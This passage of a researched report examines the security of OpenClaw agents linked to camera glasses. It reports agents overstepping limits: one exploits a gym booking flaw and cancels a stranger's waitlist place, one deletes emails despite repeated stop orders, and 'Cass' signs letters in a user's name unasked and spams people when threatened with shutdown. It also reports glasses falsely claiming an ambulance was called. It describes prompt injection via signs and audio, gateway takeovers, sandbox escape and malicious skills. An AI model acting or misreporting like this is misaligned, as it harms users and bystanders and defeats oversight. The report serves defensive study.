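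Only 2% of the requests got no response. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the other 98% got a wrong response, so the laboratory study is the only measure of accuracy. They do mention one occasion when the agent pointed out a duplicate item in the cart.

### When the camera gets it wrong

On a phone or laptop, the user sees the product before adding it. With VisionClaw, OpenClaw has only the name that Gemini gave the object. If the wearer holds up a sugar-free drink and Gemini identifies it as the ordinary version, OpenClaw searches for that version, finds an exact match and adds it to the cart. Every later step succeeds, so OpenClaw has no error to report. The wearer hears that the drink is in the cart, although it is the wrong one.

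A spoken confirmation could repeat the product's full name, size and price, but the wearer would have to catch a single wrong word by ear. An unnoticed error stays in the cart until somebody checks it. If the agent can also pay, the wearer may not find out until the parcel arrives.

Gemini can also choose the wrong object. One of the researchers asked about a printed paper without realising it had moved out of view, and VisionClaw used earlier frames to carry out the request correctly. But this also means Gemini can take "this" to mean something the wearer is no longer looking at. If a shopper picks up three cans before choosing one, the model has three possible cans to choose from.

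The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found a worse kind of false report in tests it published in November 2026. It examined six models of AI camera glasses, priced from 50 to 500 euros according to Metronieuws' *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens test 6 AI-brillen* (2026), and tried out two of them at length in simulated situations. When a tester asked for advice on resuscitating someone, the glasses answered several times that an ambulance was already on its way, though nobody had called one. Blik op Nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* reports the AP's warning that such an error in a real emergency could delay help and lead to a death.

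The AP also found that glasses misread medicine leaflets and extreme weather warnings, and disregarded safety warnings on toys for young children. One pair gave dating advice to a tester who said he was interested in a minor and showed it an AI-generated picture of a young girl. The AP has not named the brands behind these failures because it tested only a sample, according to Nieuws.nl's *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP*. The reports of the tests give no error rates, so they don't show how often glasses on sale make such mistakes, or whether expensive models make fewer.

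In the ambulance answer, the model claimed that an action was under way when none had taken place. None of these reports mentions an agent like OpenClaw, but this is the kind of false claim that matters most for one. A VisionClaw user also relies on a model's account of what happened, and "it's in your cart" sounds the same whether or not the item is there. The gateway's record of tool calls would be better evidence, but the user can't see it without a screen.

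People with poor eyesight stand to gain the most from glasses that can read and act for them, and Liu and colleagues list them among the groups who should try VisionClaw next. They are also the least able to check a label or a cart themselves. The AP's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, considers the current glasses unsafe for them too and advises manufacturers to improve the products with organisations that know these users' needs.

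### Instructions in front of the camera

The camera's pictures go into the model's input, so text in the wearer's surroundings can carry a prompt injection just as a web page can. An attacker could put the text on a poster, a sticker on a shelf or an advertising display. The camera takes in the whole scene, so it could pick up the text even if the wearer doesn't look at it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Devil in the Lens*, using photos they took with AI glasses in more than 200 real places. They used 12 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In one scenario, the wearer asks whether the path ahead is safe, and a sign near some stairs carries an instruction to answer that the road is flat. In others, planted text makes the model give the wrong direction to an exit, refuse to summarise a whiteboard or describe a person negatively.

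The attacker in these tests did not know what the wearer would ask, so Li and colleagues looked for the wording that worked best across the questions people are likely to ask in a given kind of place. The attacks succeeded in up to 96% of cases in simulation and up to 60% in real-world conditions. These are the highest rates, so they do not describe a typical model or sign. Distance, lighting and camera angle also affect whether an attack works.

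Li and colleagues wrote some of the planted text in foreign languages that the wearer could not read, and some in fluorescent lettering that a camera picks up more easily than the human eye. Foreign-language text would suit an attacker who targets tourists, who are also likely to ask their glasses what a sign means.

These experiments measured the models' answers. The models had no accounts to misuse, so the 60% is not the chance that a poster could make an agent send an email. In Imperva's test of OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored an instruction to run a script when the researcher hid the instruction in a picture. Such a command is unrelated to the user's request, whereas a false answer about the stairs fits the question. In a shop, the more promising attack would therefore be a shelf label claiming that the drink is no longer available and that assistants should order another brand.

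In VisionClaw, Gemini sees the label but only OpenClaw can act, so the attack has to make Gemini include the attacker's request in its call to OpenClaw. If it does, OpenClaw receives the request over the same connection and with the same token as the wearer's real requests. OpenClaw marks text from web pages as untrusted, but it would have no reason to mark this request, because it would appear to come from the user.

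Li and colleagues also tried two defences, and both reduced the attacks' success while leaving the models useful for their normal tasks. One is a filter that reads the text in a picture, estimates how suspicious it is and covers the most suspicious parts before the model sees them. The other looks for unusual patterns inside the model while it processes the picture. VisionClaw's users could add the filter to the phone app, but not the second defence, because Google runs the model. The filter is awkward for shopping, though, because the agent often needs to read the text on the shelf.

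### Voices near the microphone

A voice assistant has to work out who is speaking as well as what they want. Liu and colleagues don't describe any step in VisionClaw that checks whether a voice belongs to the wearer. A companion's joke or a loudspeaker announcement reaches the model in the same stream as the wearer's request.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests a deliberate version of this, in which an attacker plays instructions while the user is talking. The researchers made 2,160 attack recordings for eight scenarios and played them to 11 agents that accept audio. They altered the injected speech, for example by boosting its energy, to make the models more likely to pick it out and follow it. On average, 69.1% of the attacks succeeded against a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, and several other agents were also vulnerable.

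The agents in this experiment had tools, so it resembles OpenClaw more closely than the tests with printed signs do. But they ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful call has no real effect, and the researchers generated the recordings. An attack on a real street would also have to work despite traffic noise and a moving target. VisionClaw also used a different model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 69.1% figure may not apply to it.

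An attacker may be able to give an agent commands without audible speech. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studies instructions hidden in small changes to ordinary sounds and music. If such an attack worked when played through speakers, a shop's background music could carry a command that no customer would notice.

Filtering is harder for sound than for text. Gemini processes the wearer's speech directly, without a separate program first turning it into text. This makes replies faster but leaves no transcript for a filter to check before the model responds. The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception*, called CADV, separates overlapping voices and checks whether they are consistent. It blocked more attacks than warnings in the model's instructions did, but raised more false alarms when several people were talking,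 as they are in most shops and cafés a wearer would visit.

None of these three experiments tested glasses connected to an agent with real accounts. *Devil in the Lens* used pictures from glasses but gave the models no tools, while *Piggybacking on Perception* tested agents that had tools but weren't connected to glasses. Each half of the attack has worked separately in a laboratory. The full attack, in which an instruction from a sign or a voice passes through Gemini to OpenClaw and changes a shopping cart, is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

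### Weaknesses in the glasses

An attacker can also target the device itself. The worst published flaws concern cheap glasses that use an app called HeyCyan, including a model that the Australian retailer Kmart sold for A$89. Biometric Update's *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* reports that independent researchers who tested them for the broadcaster ABC News found more than a dozen weaknesses in the glasses, the app and its website. A person nearby could connect to certain glasses over Bluetooth without a password, take control of them and copy the stored photos and videos. In some cases the researchers could also intercept pictures and sound on their way to the phone.

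Another of the flaws could help an attacker carry out the inbox attacks described earlier. The glasses broadcast an identifier over Bluetooth, and a fault in the website let the researchers use it to find the owner's email address and date of birth. Somebody sitting near a wearer on a train could therefore learn where to send a hostile email, and if an agent reads that inbox, the attacker doesn't need to be near the glasses again.

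The AP found similar faults in several of the glasses it tested in the Netherlands. Someone nearby could connect without permission, view recordings or even operate the camera. The AP chose the glasses from a market that includes Meta, RayNeo, Rokid and HTC, according to TechRadar's *Don’t buy AI smart glasses, warns Dutch privacy watchdog*. It has not said which brands had which faults, so buyers cannot tell which models to avoid.

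Meta's own glasses are harder to break into, but it can be done. The Device Access Toolkit, which VisionClaw needs, includes a helper app that runs on the glasses. Cybernews' *Researcher bypasses Meta's smart glasses security* reports that a researcher who goes by Paula found that the glasses did not check whether this app came from Meta. She replaced it with her own version and could type commands on the glasses from her phone. Meta fixed this in the next version of the glasses' software, but Paula got around the new check by changing one byte in a settings file that the phone downloads from Meta.

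The researcher had borrowed the glasses for the purpose, and her access was limited to what an ordinary app is allowed to do. Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, stresses that the hack wasn't easy. Attackers are more likely to reach most wearers through an exposed gateway or a malicious email. Still, Arntz's employer, the security company Malwarebytes, warns that malicious code could send stored recordings to an attacker.

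Code on the glasses could also give orders to an attached agent if it could replace the sound from the microphone, because the wearer gives orders by voice. It could not simply read the gateway token, which is on the phone. The published attacks on either kind of glasses involve copying recordings or controlling the device, and nobody is known to have used one to command an agent.

### People around the wearer

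Everyone in front of the camera becomes part of the agent's input, whether they want to or not. Liu and colleagues distinguish the worry that someone might be recording you from the worry that their AI "might be identifying and searching me". Besides storing a stranger's picture, as any camera can, an agent can look the stranger up, write down what it finds and use it in a later conversation.

In their own study, the agent needed only a name to research someone. While walking across campus, one of the researchers started with a colleague's name in an email and had the agent find the colleague's citations, PhD adviser, publications and grant history. The agent then saved a summary in its memory. A name badge in view of the camera would provide the same starting point.

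Face recognition makes it possible to look up a stranger without knowing their name. In *Eyes Wide Open*, Juma describes how two Harvard students linked footage from Meta's glasses to outside face-recognition tools and obtained strangers' names and home addresses in real time. Juma works for the security company ESET, which sells protection against such threats, but the students carried out the demonstration themselves. Liu and colleagues don't describe any face recognition in VisionClaw, but a wearer could probably add it, since OpenClaw accepts add-ons from anyone.

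Microphones raise the same problem. During a casual conversation, one of the researchers decided it was worth keeping and told the agent to "save this conversation to memory". This worked because the microphone had been on throughout, which the other person may not have known. Owners of Meta's glasses have also found recordings of private conversations that had started without the wake phrase, according to *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase* (Arntz, 2026). Meta says it has fixed the fault but has not explained what went wrong or what happened to the audio.

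Liu and colleagues were less worried about the wearer's privacy because, they argued, all the data stays under the user's control. This is hard to reconcile with a design that streams pictures to Google. Juma also mentions a Swedish newspaper's finding that contractors had reviewed footage from Meta's glasses, including scenes of people using their bank accounts. An agent's memory stores another copy on the wearer's own computer, and anyone who hijacks the agent can ask for it.

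Bystanders have few ways to tell whether smart glasses are recording them. Almost all the glasses the AP examined had recording lights that were hard to see and easy to tape over. Most kept filming with the light covered, although their manufacturers claim this is impossible. In September 2026, the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond found that Meta's software updates had failed to prevent covert filming with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, according to IamExpat's *AI glasses could put people's lives at risk, Dutch authorities warn*.

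Some people now use phone apps that search for the Bluetooth signals of smart glasses. The makers of one, Zuckoff, admit in Tom's Guide's *People are using $30 gadgets to spot smart glasses filming them* that glasses can stop sending these signals once they have connected to their owner's phone, so the app may miss them. An alert also doesn't prove that anyone is recording. Even a bright, tamper-proof light would show a stranger only that the camera is on, not whether an agent is searching for their name.

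The AP, which had already warned that filming bystanders is almost always illegal, now advises consumers not to buy AI camera glasses. It has not ruled out a ban, but says it would have to be legally sound, workable and proportionate, and take account of blind and partially sighted people who benefit from the glasses. The Consumentenbond has taken Meta to court to make it change its glasses and their default settings or stop selling them. Amsterdam District Court scheduled the hearing for 26 November 2026.

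In Australia, the privacy regulator is investigating the Chinese company behind HeyCyan, and Kmart has stopped selling its camera glasses online. The regulator has also pointed out that Australian privacy rules generally apply to whoever holds the personal information, so they may not cover the company that made or sold the glasses if another company's software collects the data. A home-built agent makes it even harder for a bystander to get a picture deleted, because copies may be with Google, with the provider of OpenClaw's model and on the computer of a wearer whose name the bystander never learned.

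## How can the agent's own software and add-ons be compromised?

OpenClaw's gateway, tools and skills are ordinary software, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in them without using prompt injection. Someone who breaks into the gateway can give the agent orders as if they were its owner, and a model that resists every prompt injection offers no protection against this.

Most of OpenClaw's published flaws are of this kind. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories (notices in which a project describes a flaw) from 31 January to 15 April 2026.

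| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handover of tool calls to the tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's input | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The low number for the model's input doesn't make prompt injection rare, because projects mostly publish advisories for faults they can patch.

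### Gateways open to the internet

By default the gateway accepts connections only from its own computer, and early versions automatically approved these local connections as if they came from the owner. This was unsafe when people ran OpenClaw on a server behind a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. Because the proxy runs on the same machine, every request it passes on appears to be local. Unless the user had listed the proxy in the gateway's settings, the gateway treated strangers on the internet as the owner. SOCRadar explains that OpenClaw had a cryptographic check for new devices, but local connections could skip it. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that the gateway also had authentication switched off by default until late January 2026.

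The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly drew attention to the problem that month. He used Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, to look for the title of the gateway's control page. Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* puts the number of visible gateways at over 900, while HackingPassion's *OpenClaw Moltbot Clawdbot Security Nightmare* gives over 1,800. According to HackingPassion, eight gateways let anyone run commands and read the settings, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were somewhere in between, so a gateway that was visible online was not necessarily open.

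Later scans found far more. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 gateways on 31 January, again by page title, and most still required a token. In early February, the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for live control panels and found 40,214 on 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the installations vulnerable.

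SecurityScorecard's count reached 135,000 later in February. On 31 March, a search of Censys's data that identified the software by its responses found 63,070, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) concludes that exposure had fallen by about half. That comparison is shaky because the two figures come from different companies' scanners. Censys's count roughly tripled between January and March, although its January search used only the project's two earlier names and probably missed some installations. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 245,000. Tens of thousands of gateways were certainly reachable in the spring of 2026, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many would have given a stranger access.

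Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway in January, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Within hours, attackers were sending it commands written for OpenClaw's own protocol. Pluto Security's *Moltbot(Clawdbot) in the Wild* attributes most risky set-ups to ordinary people who skipped basic precautions, for example by leaving a test server running permanently.

### Takeover through the owner's browser

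Even if the gateway isn't exposed to the internet, an attacker can reach it through the owner's browser, which can still connect to it. In CVE-2026-25253, a single click on an attacker's link made the owner's browser connect to the attacker's server as if it were the gateway and send it the gateway token. The attacker could then use the token to run commands on the owner's machine. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40000 Instances Vulnerable* rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

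Suwansathit and colleagues describe a similar fault in OpenClaw, whose code for outgoing messages logged in to whatever gateway address it received. The developers fixed it by making the code ignore that address and use the one in the owner's settings.

The ClawJacked attack, which Oasis Security (2026) disclosed on 26 February, required only that the owner visit a hostile website. Browsers allow a web page to open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a program on the same computer. The hostile page used such a connection to guess the gateway's password. The gateway limited repeated guesses but exempted local connections, so the page could make hundreds of guesses a second. At 200 a second, trying the 10,000 most common passwords takes less than a minute. Once it had the password, the page registered itself as a trusted device, and the gateway approved it without asking the owner.

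The attacker could then question the agent, copy its settings and run commands on connected devices. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25, according to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026). *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name ClawJacked for the one-click flaw, which is a separate vulnerability.

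### Impostors in the chat

The owner can list the people whose chat messages the agent should obey. For several messaging services, OpenClaw checked senders against that list by display name or username, which people can change. If the list contained "alice", any user of the chat service Nextcloud Talk could rename themselves "alice" and give the agent orders. On Telegram, a stranger could claim a username that someone on the list had given up.

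Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories with this cause. Different developers had written the connection to each service, and they had no shared code for checking identity. The project's tests had also treated matching by name as a feature. In the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram fixes, the developers removed name matching and kept only matching by permanent account number. They also added a repair command that looks up the account numbers for Telegram usernames in old lists.

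### Sandbox escapes and leftovers between sessions

Some owners run the agent's tools in a sandbox. The security company Cyera found a flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-44112, that let attackers get around this protection. It was rated 9.6 for severity. OpenClaw checked a file's destination before writing the file, and an attacker who switched the destination between those two steps could put the file outside the sandbox. The attacker could then alter the agent's settings or install a lasting back door. ClawSpiral reports that the maintainers have patched this flaw and three others that Cyera disclosed in April.

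The list of permitted shell commands had a more basic weakness, because OpenClaw decided whether to allow a command by checking its text. Many commands accept abbreviated options, so a rule that looks for the full word misses the short form. The rules could also miss commands run through BusyBox, a single program that contains many others, because its name alone doesn't show which of them will run. Suwansathit and colleagues count 77 advisories about these rules, many of which describe different ways to exploit the assumption that a command's text shows what it will do.

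An attacker's text can also pass from one session to another through the agent's logs. An attacker could send requests to a publicly reachable OpenClaw gateway that left chosen text in its log file. Because the agent sometimes reads its own logs to diagnose a fault, that text could enter the model's input days later, looking like technical information. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.13, released on 14 February. The company Eye Security, quoted by The Hacker News, expected such an attack to manipulate the agent's decisions rather than take it over instantly, since the model still had to act on the text.

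OpenClaw's developers designed the software for one trusted person per agent, so people who share an agent also share its access to tools. If a family shares an agent to control the lamps, and that agent can also use one member's email and Amazon accounts, everyone in the family in effect has access to those accounts too. The project advises using a separate agent and separate credentials for each group of people who trust one another.

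### What a phone or a pair of glasses adds

VisionClaw's setup opens the gateway to the home network, where a visitor's phone or a cheap internet-connected television can also try to connect. A wearer who picks up a can in a shop is usually on a mobile network, so the cart request can reach a gateway at home only if the user creates a route in from outside. This is where people misconfigure proxies. According to Censys, OpenClaw's documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection with its own login, so that the gateway can stay off the public internet.

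Malware that can read the phone app's storage, or someone with the unlocked phone, could copy the gateway token. Deleting the app doesn't cancel the token, so the owner has to replace it on the gateway.

OpenClaw's companion apps also put the devices they run on at risk, because the gateway can send commands to any device connected as a node, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*. Ying and colleagues list the camera, screen recording and location among the functions nodes make available. An attacker who got in through ClawJacked might therefore have been able to use the phone to watch its owner. VisionClaw sends the gateway only written tasks, so the attacker wouldn't get images from the glasses this way.

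### Malicious skills

When a user installs a skill, OpenClaw adds the skill's instructions to the model's input with the same authority as the owner's. Suwansathit and colleagues found no signature check to show who wrote the file or whether anyone had altered it. An attacker who gets a skill installed doesn't need the tricks that a hostile web page uses, because the agent is supposed to follow skills.

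O'Reilly showed how easily a skill could be used to hack people. He uploaded one called "What Would Elon Do" and used a script to add 4,000 fake downloads, because ClawHub showed download counts to people choosing skills. Users who ran it saw a message saying he had hacked them harmlessly, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

Other uploads were harmful. Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed a skill named `yahoofinance`, which was presented as a tool for fetching share prices but contained no function for doing so. Its instructions listed a helper program as a requirement, and the agent passed this on to the user as a normal installation step. On Windows the user downloaded an encrypted archive, while on a Mac the user pasted in a command that appeared to come from a reputable address but fetched a script from the attacker's server.

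A virus scanner would have found little in that skill, because the harmful code was on other websites and the skill itself was a page of plausible English. Many honest skills also ask users to download something or run a command, so a scanner that flagged every such request would raise many false alarms. A skill's author can also change it after it has passed a check. ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities* recorded 661 code changes in monitored skills, some of which added suspicious behaviour to skills that had been safe.

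In the best-known count, the security company Koi used an OpenClaw agent to search ClawHub and reported 341 malicious skills, as listed by the SANS Internet Storm Center. In March 2026, ClawSecure found signs of the same campaign, ClawHavoc, in 539 of about 2,890 popular skills. ClawAudit (2026) scanned 19,461 skills and flagged 1,555 (8%) as dangerous. It found patterns of credential theft in 1,909 skills, so it did not flag every skill with such a pattern as dangerous. ClawSecure and ClawAudit both promote scanning tools, and their totals are better read as numbers of skills to inspect than as counts of malware.

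ClawHub now scans skills automatically and marks suspicious ones, and authors can appeal for a new scan. In a spring 2026 post, OpenClaw reports closing more than 700 moderation cases in a month, about 460 of them appeals by authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. So many false alarms also put users at risk, because people who often see warnings on harmless skills learn to click past them. A skill without a warning can still be unsafe, for the reasons that made `yahoofinance` hard to catch.

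### Careless skills and stolen credentials

A skill can also leak a credential accidentally. If its instructions direct the agent to write a secret key into a command, the key becomes part of the model's input. OpenClaw then sends it to the model's provider and may keep it in transcripts and logs, where a later injection could expose it. Wang and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. ClawSecure lists credential exposure among the most common faults and reports that 99.3% of the skills it audited lacked a file declaring the permissions they need, so users can't easily tell beforehand which accounts or files a skill will access. OpenClaw has begun to replace secrets in its settings with references, so that the model can use a key without the key appearing in its input.

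Malware on the user's computer can steal the agent's data without going through the agent. Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* reports that OpenClaw stored access tokens, user profiles and memories as plain text. This makes them easy targets for infostealers, programs that search a computer for passwords and login cookies and send them to a criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that attackers were already using infostealers against agents. One copied folder could contain the gateway token, the keys to several services and months of notes about the owner. The owner would then have to replace every credential the agent had used.

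### What open source changes

Because anyone can read OpenClaw's code, outsiders found many of these faults and often supplied fixes. O'Reilly submitted some and praised Steinberger for responding at once and without ego. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the security company AISLE used its own AI system to find 15 vulnerabilities within a couple of weeks and helped fix them. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies have contributed engineers, money or tools.

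The attention also brought many bad reports. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports, published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Steinberger complains that many reports only described intended behaviour, such as running commands. He has an interest in presenting them that way, but the figures show that a raw count of reports exaggerates the danger. Still, 535 published flaws in under four months is a lot for software that holds people's logins.

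Commercial products have serious flaws too. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that researchers found a poisoned file could steal credentials through Anthropic's Claude Code Desktop, and that they got around the company's first fix before it released a complete one. Public code doesn't guarantee that a project will disclose its flaws, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes how the company behind OpenCode, another open-source agent, fixed a critical flaw in September 2026 without publishing an advisory, so users had no notice that they needed to update. OpenClaw's practice of publishing advisories is better, even though having hundreds of them makes it look worse than OpenCode.

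The main disadvantage of open source here is that users have to install, configure and update the software themselves. A company that runs an agent as an online service controls how the servers are set up and can fix the agent for all its customers at once. OpenClaw users choose their own network settings and skills, and nobody reviews the result. Even if the developers write a fix in a day, it protects users only once they install it, and attackers can study the published fix to see exactly what was wrong with older versions.

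### The project's security at the end of 2026

The strongest evidence of improvement is an audit of OpenClaw by the security company Trail of Bits. It was part of Patch the Planet, a programme run with OpenAI in which engineers use AI models to search important open-source software for flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises OpenClaw's own account of the audit, which lists two high-severity, 16 medium and six low-severity vulnerabilities, all 24 of them confirmed. None was critical, whereas Suwansathit and colleagues had counted seven critical advisories for the gateway alone by mid-April.

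OpenClaw versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS (long-term support) fix every audit finding that needed action. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but OpenAI backs the audit programme and also supports OpenClaw, so the audit is less independent than one by a disinterested party. The audit covered the framework, so third-party skills and separate clients such as VisionClaw can still have their own faults.

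Several of the flaws arose because OpenClaw checked permissions at the start of a task but did not consistently enforce them afterward. A limit on the original request might not carry over to a later step, or the agent might act on something the check had not covered. The auditors also found that long-running tasks need repeated checks so that revoked access ends immediately. If a wearer loses the phone, replacing the token prevents a thief from giving new commands, but any task the thief has already started must also stop.

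## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can delete, send or cancel the wrong thing even when it reads no deceptive pages and its software has no flaws. The published cases have four main causes: an ambiguous request, an instruction that drops out of the model's input, a failed tool call that the agent retries, and more access than the task needs. Excess access usually appears alongside another cause, because a mistaken action does damage only if the agent can carry it out.

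### Requests with more than one meaning

People leave a lot unsaid when they ask for something, especially aloud. A wearer who holds up a drink and asks "can I get this cheaper?" may want to hear a price or may want the agent to replace the one already in the cart. The model picks one interpretation and acts on it.

A case from August 2026 shows how far an agent's interpretation of a request can stray from what the user meant. Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude to book him into a popular morning gym class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), which draws on a story by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether the agent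 could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list, which moved Andrew up to third.

The agent reported that it had been testing whether the software checked who was cancelling a reservation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*. The software didn't check. When Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, it said it couldn't. He then had the agent write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

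Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent treated the question as permission to try. This ambiguity only partly explains what happened, because even an explicit request for a better place would not normally include removing a stranger. The agent could do so because the gym's software let any user cancel anyone's place. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that the removed member would have had to rejoin at the back of the list, and that nothing suggests anyone told them why they had lost their place.

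### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw to sort old email. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without waiting for her approval.

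Yue says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. This happens when the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, fills up. Everything in the agent loop takes up room there, including each email the agent opens. Her restriction was a few words in an early message, and by her account the summary left it out. The agent then continued clearing old mail without that restriction.

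Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands to trash everything older than a certain date. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes.

Readers later told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Each of her messages contained other words, so OpenClaw may have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation instead of halting. If so, a panicking user had to know the exact command to stop it.

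The agent later wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Archived mail stays in the account, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored most of it. Neither her posts nor the press reports give the number of emails she recovered.

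When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is compatible with her explanation that the agent lost the instruction during compaction, because her question had just repeated it. A model generates a confession the same way it generates any other text, so a confession is poor evidence of what went wrong. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that no session logs or report from OpenClaw's developers are public, so compaction remains Yue's own diagnosis. Another possible explanation is that an instruction to "be proactive" was still in the agent's files. Yue had earlier removed all the ones she could find, but she told one commenter that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

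After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into its memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware explains, so a lasting rule is better kept there than in the chat. The model can still fail to follow a rule in its input, as Varonis's test agent did when it emailed passwords to "Dan".

In VisionClaw, an instruction can also be lost without compaction, because OpenClaw receives only the sentence that Gemini writes for each task. If a wearer tells Gemini in the morning not to send anything without asking, and Gemini leaves that out of its call in the afternoon, the restriction never reaches OpenClaw, which sends the emails.

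### Hannah Fry's agent and the paperclips

An ordinary program usually stops when a step fails, but OpenClaw looks for another way. The Scientific American article *OpenClaw* describes it finding, installing and troubleshooting tools to get past any obstacle. This is useful when a link is out of date, but wasteful when the obstacle is permanent.

In May 2026, the British mathematician Hannah Fry published a video of an experiment with Brendan Maginnis, the head of Sourcery AI, and an engineer called Ali. They gave an OpenClaw agent named Cass a real credit card and asked it to buy 50 paperclips. According to Claw Times, Cass found a good offer, but the shop's bot defences blocked the purchase. Cass kept trying but never got the paperclips, and ran up more than $100 in API fees, the charges for using the language model. Fry says "hundreds of dollars" in the video, so the exact sum is uncertain.

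The money therefore went to the model's provider and not to a shop, so a limit on what Cass could spend in shops would not have saved it. The fees grew so fast because Cass sent the model the entire chat history with every call. If each step adds *k* tokens (the short pieces of text by which providers charge) and the agent resends everything each time, then *n* steps use

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens.

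Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the agent resends the whole history every time, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens. Ten steps then use 110,000 tokens and cost 55 cents, while a hundred steps use 10.1 million and cost about $50, roughly 92 times as much. Providers often discount repeated text, which slows this growth. Compaction also lowers the bill by shortening the history, but it may drop an instruction such as Yue's.

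Other users have had larger bills. *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, a blog post by the payment-card company Privacy.com, mentions one who spent over $3,600 in a month and another who spent $200 in a day. It attributes such bills to tasks stuck in loops and badly configured "heartbeat" settings, which wake the agent at intervals. Privacy.com sells cards with spending limits, so it has a reason to publicise these cases, and the post doesn't show how common they are.

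Cass also did things nobody had asked for. When Fry had it report a pothole, it found the right address at the London borough of Greenwich and also contacted her Member of Parliament. It signed the letter with Fry's real name next to its own email address, and she had not authorised this. Later the team told it to sell novelty mugs and warned that they would switch it off if it sold none by morning. Cass flooded inboxes and social media with advertisements, and wrote to the Science Museum and a technology journalist. The instruction didn't limit how Cass could sell the mugs, and the threat pushed Cass to try everything it could.

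The experiment's best-known result, the leak of Cass's passwords, came from a deliberate deception of the kind Varonis tested by email. The team added Cass to a WhatsApp group with "George", who was really Fry posing as a software engineer on another phone number, and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass's memory was being wiped and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass then posted its API keys, usernames and passwords in the group and on a public website. Better handling of errors or ambiguous requests would not have stopped the leak.

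### When a reply goes missing

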